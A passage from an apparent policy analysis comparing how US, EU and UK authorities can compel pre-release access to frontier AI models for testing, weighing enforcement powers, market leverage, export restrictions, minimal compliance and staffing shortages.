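| Who rules | The NSA, through its recommendations | The secretary of commerce | The European Commission |
| When | Before release | At least every six months | When the Commission sees a need |
| Penalty for refusing access | None reported | Up to $1 million a day per violation, and a court order | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
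| Appeal | None reported | A hearing, then federal court, against an emergency order | The Court of Justice of the EU |

The EU's power is more useful for investigating a product that people already use than for checking a model before launch. The act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the EU market, and it doesn't require a routine government test or a waiting period. A developer could therefore comply fully and still launch a model that the AI Office had never seen.

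The Commission issued binding requests in late August, within weeks of getting the power to enforce them, which suggests that it intends to use its powers. But a request doesn't guarantee a good test, and it's harder to know how much the developers' staff will do beyond what the request requires.

UK AISI has no such power, but it had access to Mythos Preview by April 2026, when the AI Office did not. It isn't clear whether the AI Office got access later. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, another model with strong cyber abilities, before its release in September.

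The EU's enforcement powers can't have directly caused the difference in April, because they didn't take effect until almost four months later. Even with those powers, the Commission might have struggled to demand access to a model that Anthropic hadn't released to the public. Anthropic may have avoided the AI Office because it knew the office would soon be able to act on what it learned, but UK AISI's skill and close relationship with its American counterpart explain the choice at least as well. The case shows that the prospect of enforcement didn't secure early access, but it is poor evidence that this prospect drove Anthropic away.

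### Britain's leverage over American developers

Most of the developers whose models UK AISI tests are American. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by delaying its launch there or leaving the market.

If Britain accounts for 4% of a developer's sales, a 60-day delay to the British launch alone costs the developer 2.4 days of worldwide sales. At the 10% risk used earlier, the average loss is about a quarter of a day's sales, which is little reason to leave the British market. But the developer might well launch in Britain last, so that the test doesn't delay sales elsewhere.

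Technology companies have both delayed and withdrawn products in Europe. Meta launched its Threads app in Britain in July 2023 but not in the EU until December, amid uncertainty about EU rules. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later with some changes. Both cases suggest that a delay or a short withdrawal is more likely than a permanent withdrawal, though neither involved testing models for dangerous abilities.

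UK AISI now often sees a model before anyone can buy it. If a law tied access to a model's British launch, and that launch came late, UK AISI might be entitled to the model only after Americans had been using it for a month. By then a criminal abroad could have used the model to attack a British hospital, even though it was not yet on sale in Britain. The legal duty would then give UK AISI less than today's voluntary access does, unless developers kept providing that as well.

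Parliament could instead require access before a launch anywhere in the world, and let a British regulator delay that launch. This would protect the public better but cost developers far more. If Britain provides 4% of a developer's sales, that equals less than 15 days of worldwide sales a year. A 10% risk of a 60-day worldwide delay means an expected loss of six days' sales per launch, or 18 days a year for a developer with three launches. On these invented numbers, the developer would do better to leave the British market. Britain has more hold over Google DeepMind, which is based in London and can't move its staff as easily as OpenAI can switch off a product.

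American policy also limits what a British duty could secure. When the US government restricts foreign access, as it did in June and reportedly again in September, a developer under that duty would have to break British law or go against the US government's wishes. An American company would almost certainly side with the US government, because its offices, staff and largest customers are in the United States. The dedicated regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes would face the same problem.

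UK AISI regained access in October after Kanishka Narayan lobbied the White House. An agreement with the US government that exempted British testers from export orders would help more with this kind of interruption than a British statute. The statute would be more useful against a developer that refused access for its own reasons. It would probably work best if it required something modest, such as access to a model 30 days before its British launch, while UK AISI kept its voluntary agreements for earlier and deeper access.

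### Where the tradeoff could reappear

A developer facing a compulsory test would most likely deliver the model, answer the questions it was asked and offer nothing more. The earlier calculation showed that a strict tester with only the access the law requires may protect the public no better than an adviser with full access. The evidence for such minimal compliance comes from other industries and includes Eli Lilly's incomplete application for Oraflex. Compulsory testing of frontier models is too new to show how AI developers respond to it, although they have already given testers little time in some voluntary tests.

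Developers might also do less of their own testing so that they have less to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell showed why this can happen in theory, and Kolt and colleagues warned of it for AI, but nobody has measured it among frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would remove part of the incentive through a narrow exception for deception tests, much like the one in the Illinois act. It has no such exception for a loss of control during a test, so a developer that ran risky experiments would still have more to report than one that didn't.

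Litigation could delay access or discourage a regulator from asking for it. Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon shows that a developer will challenge the US government over a decision that hurts it. But Anthropic complied at once with the Fable 5 order, despite doubts about the order's legal basis. Its compliance is weak evidence about a testing law, since an order backed by immediate penalties leaves less time to sue than a request for documents does. The FRONTIER Act would limit lawsuits over emergency orders by sending them to one court and leaving the order in force unless a judge suspended it. The Act has no equivalent limits for disputes over a verifier's access, so a developer could argue for months about what was "reasonably necessary".

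Developers could also lobby over who the law covers. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the draft before the FRONTIER Act relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded company with no products could have trained frontier models without having any duties under it. The bill as introduced instead applies its basic duties to any company that passes the computing threshold. The under secretary could later raise the thresholds but not lower them. A developer that persuaded the office to raise one might escape the duty, while a safety group that wanted wider coverage would have to go back to Congress. There is no direct evidence that developers asked for this rule, and it also has an innocent purpose, because a fixed threshold would cover more small companies every year as computing gets cheaper.

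The evidence is strongest for a shortage of testers. CAISI has $10 million a year for its existing work, and an agency with too few staff can't use a new power, however well Congress drafts it. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer can launch its model if the government misses a deadline, so a shortage of testers would lead directly to models being released.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the under secretary's duties, which include licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions and provides no budget for it. Developers would pay fees, but these would cover only a registration scheme. The office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for the verifiers.

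The drafters seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers too, since the bill requires an annual report to Congress on how many exist and whether they can meet demand. The duty to hire one cannot start until the office has licensed a verifier with room for a client, and the earliest start date may be up to a year after that. If the office never licensed one, the largest developers would never have to give a verifier access.
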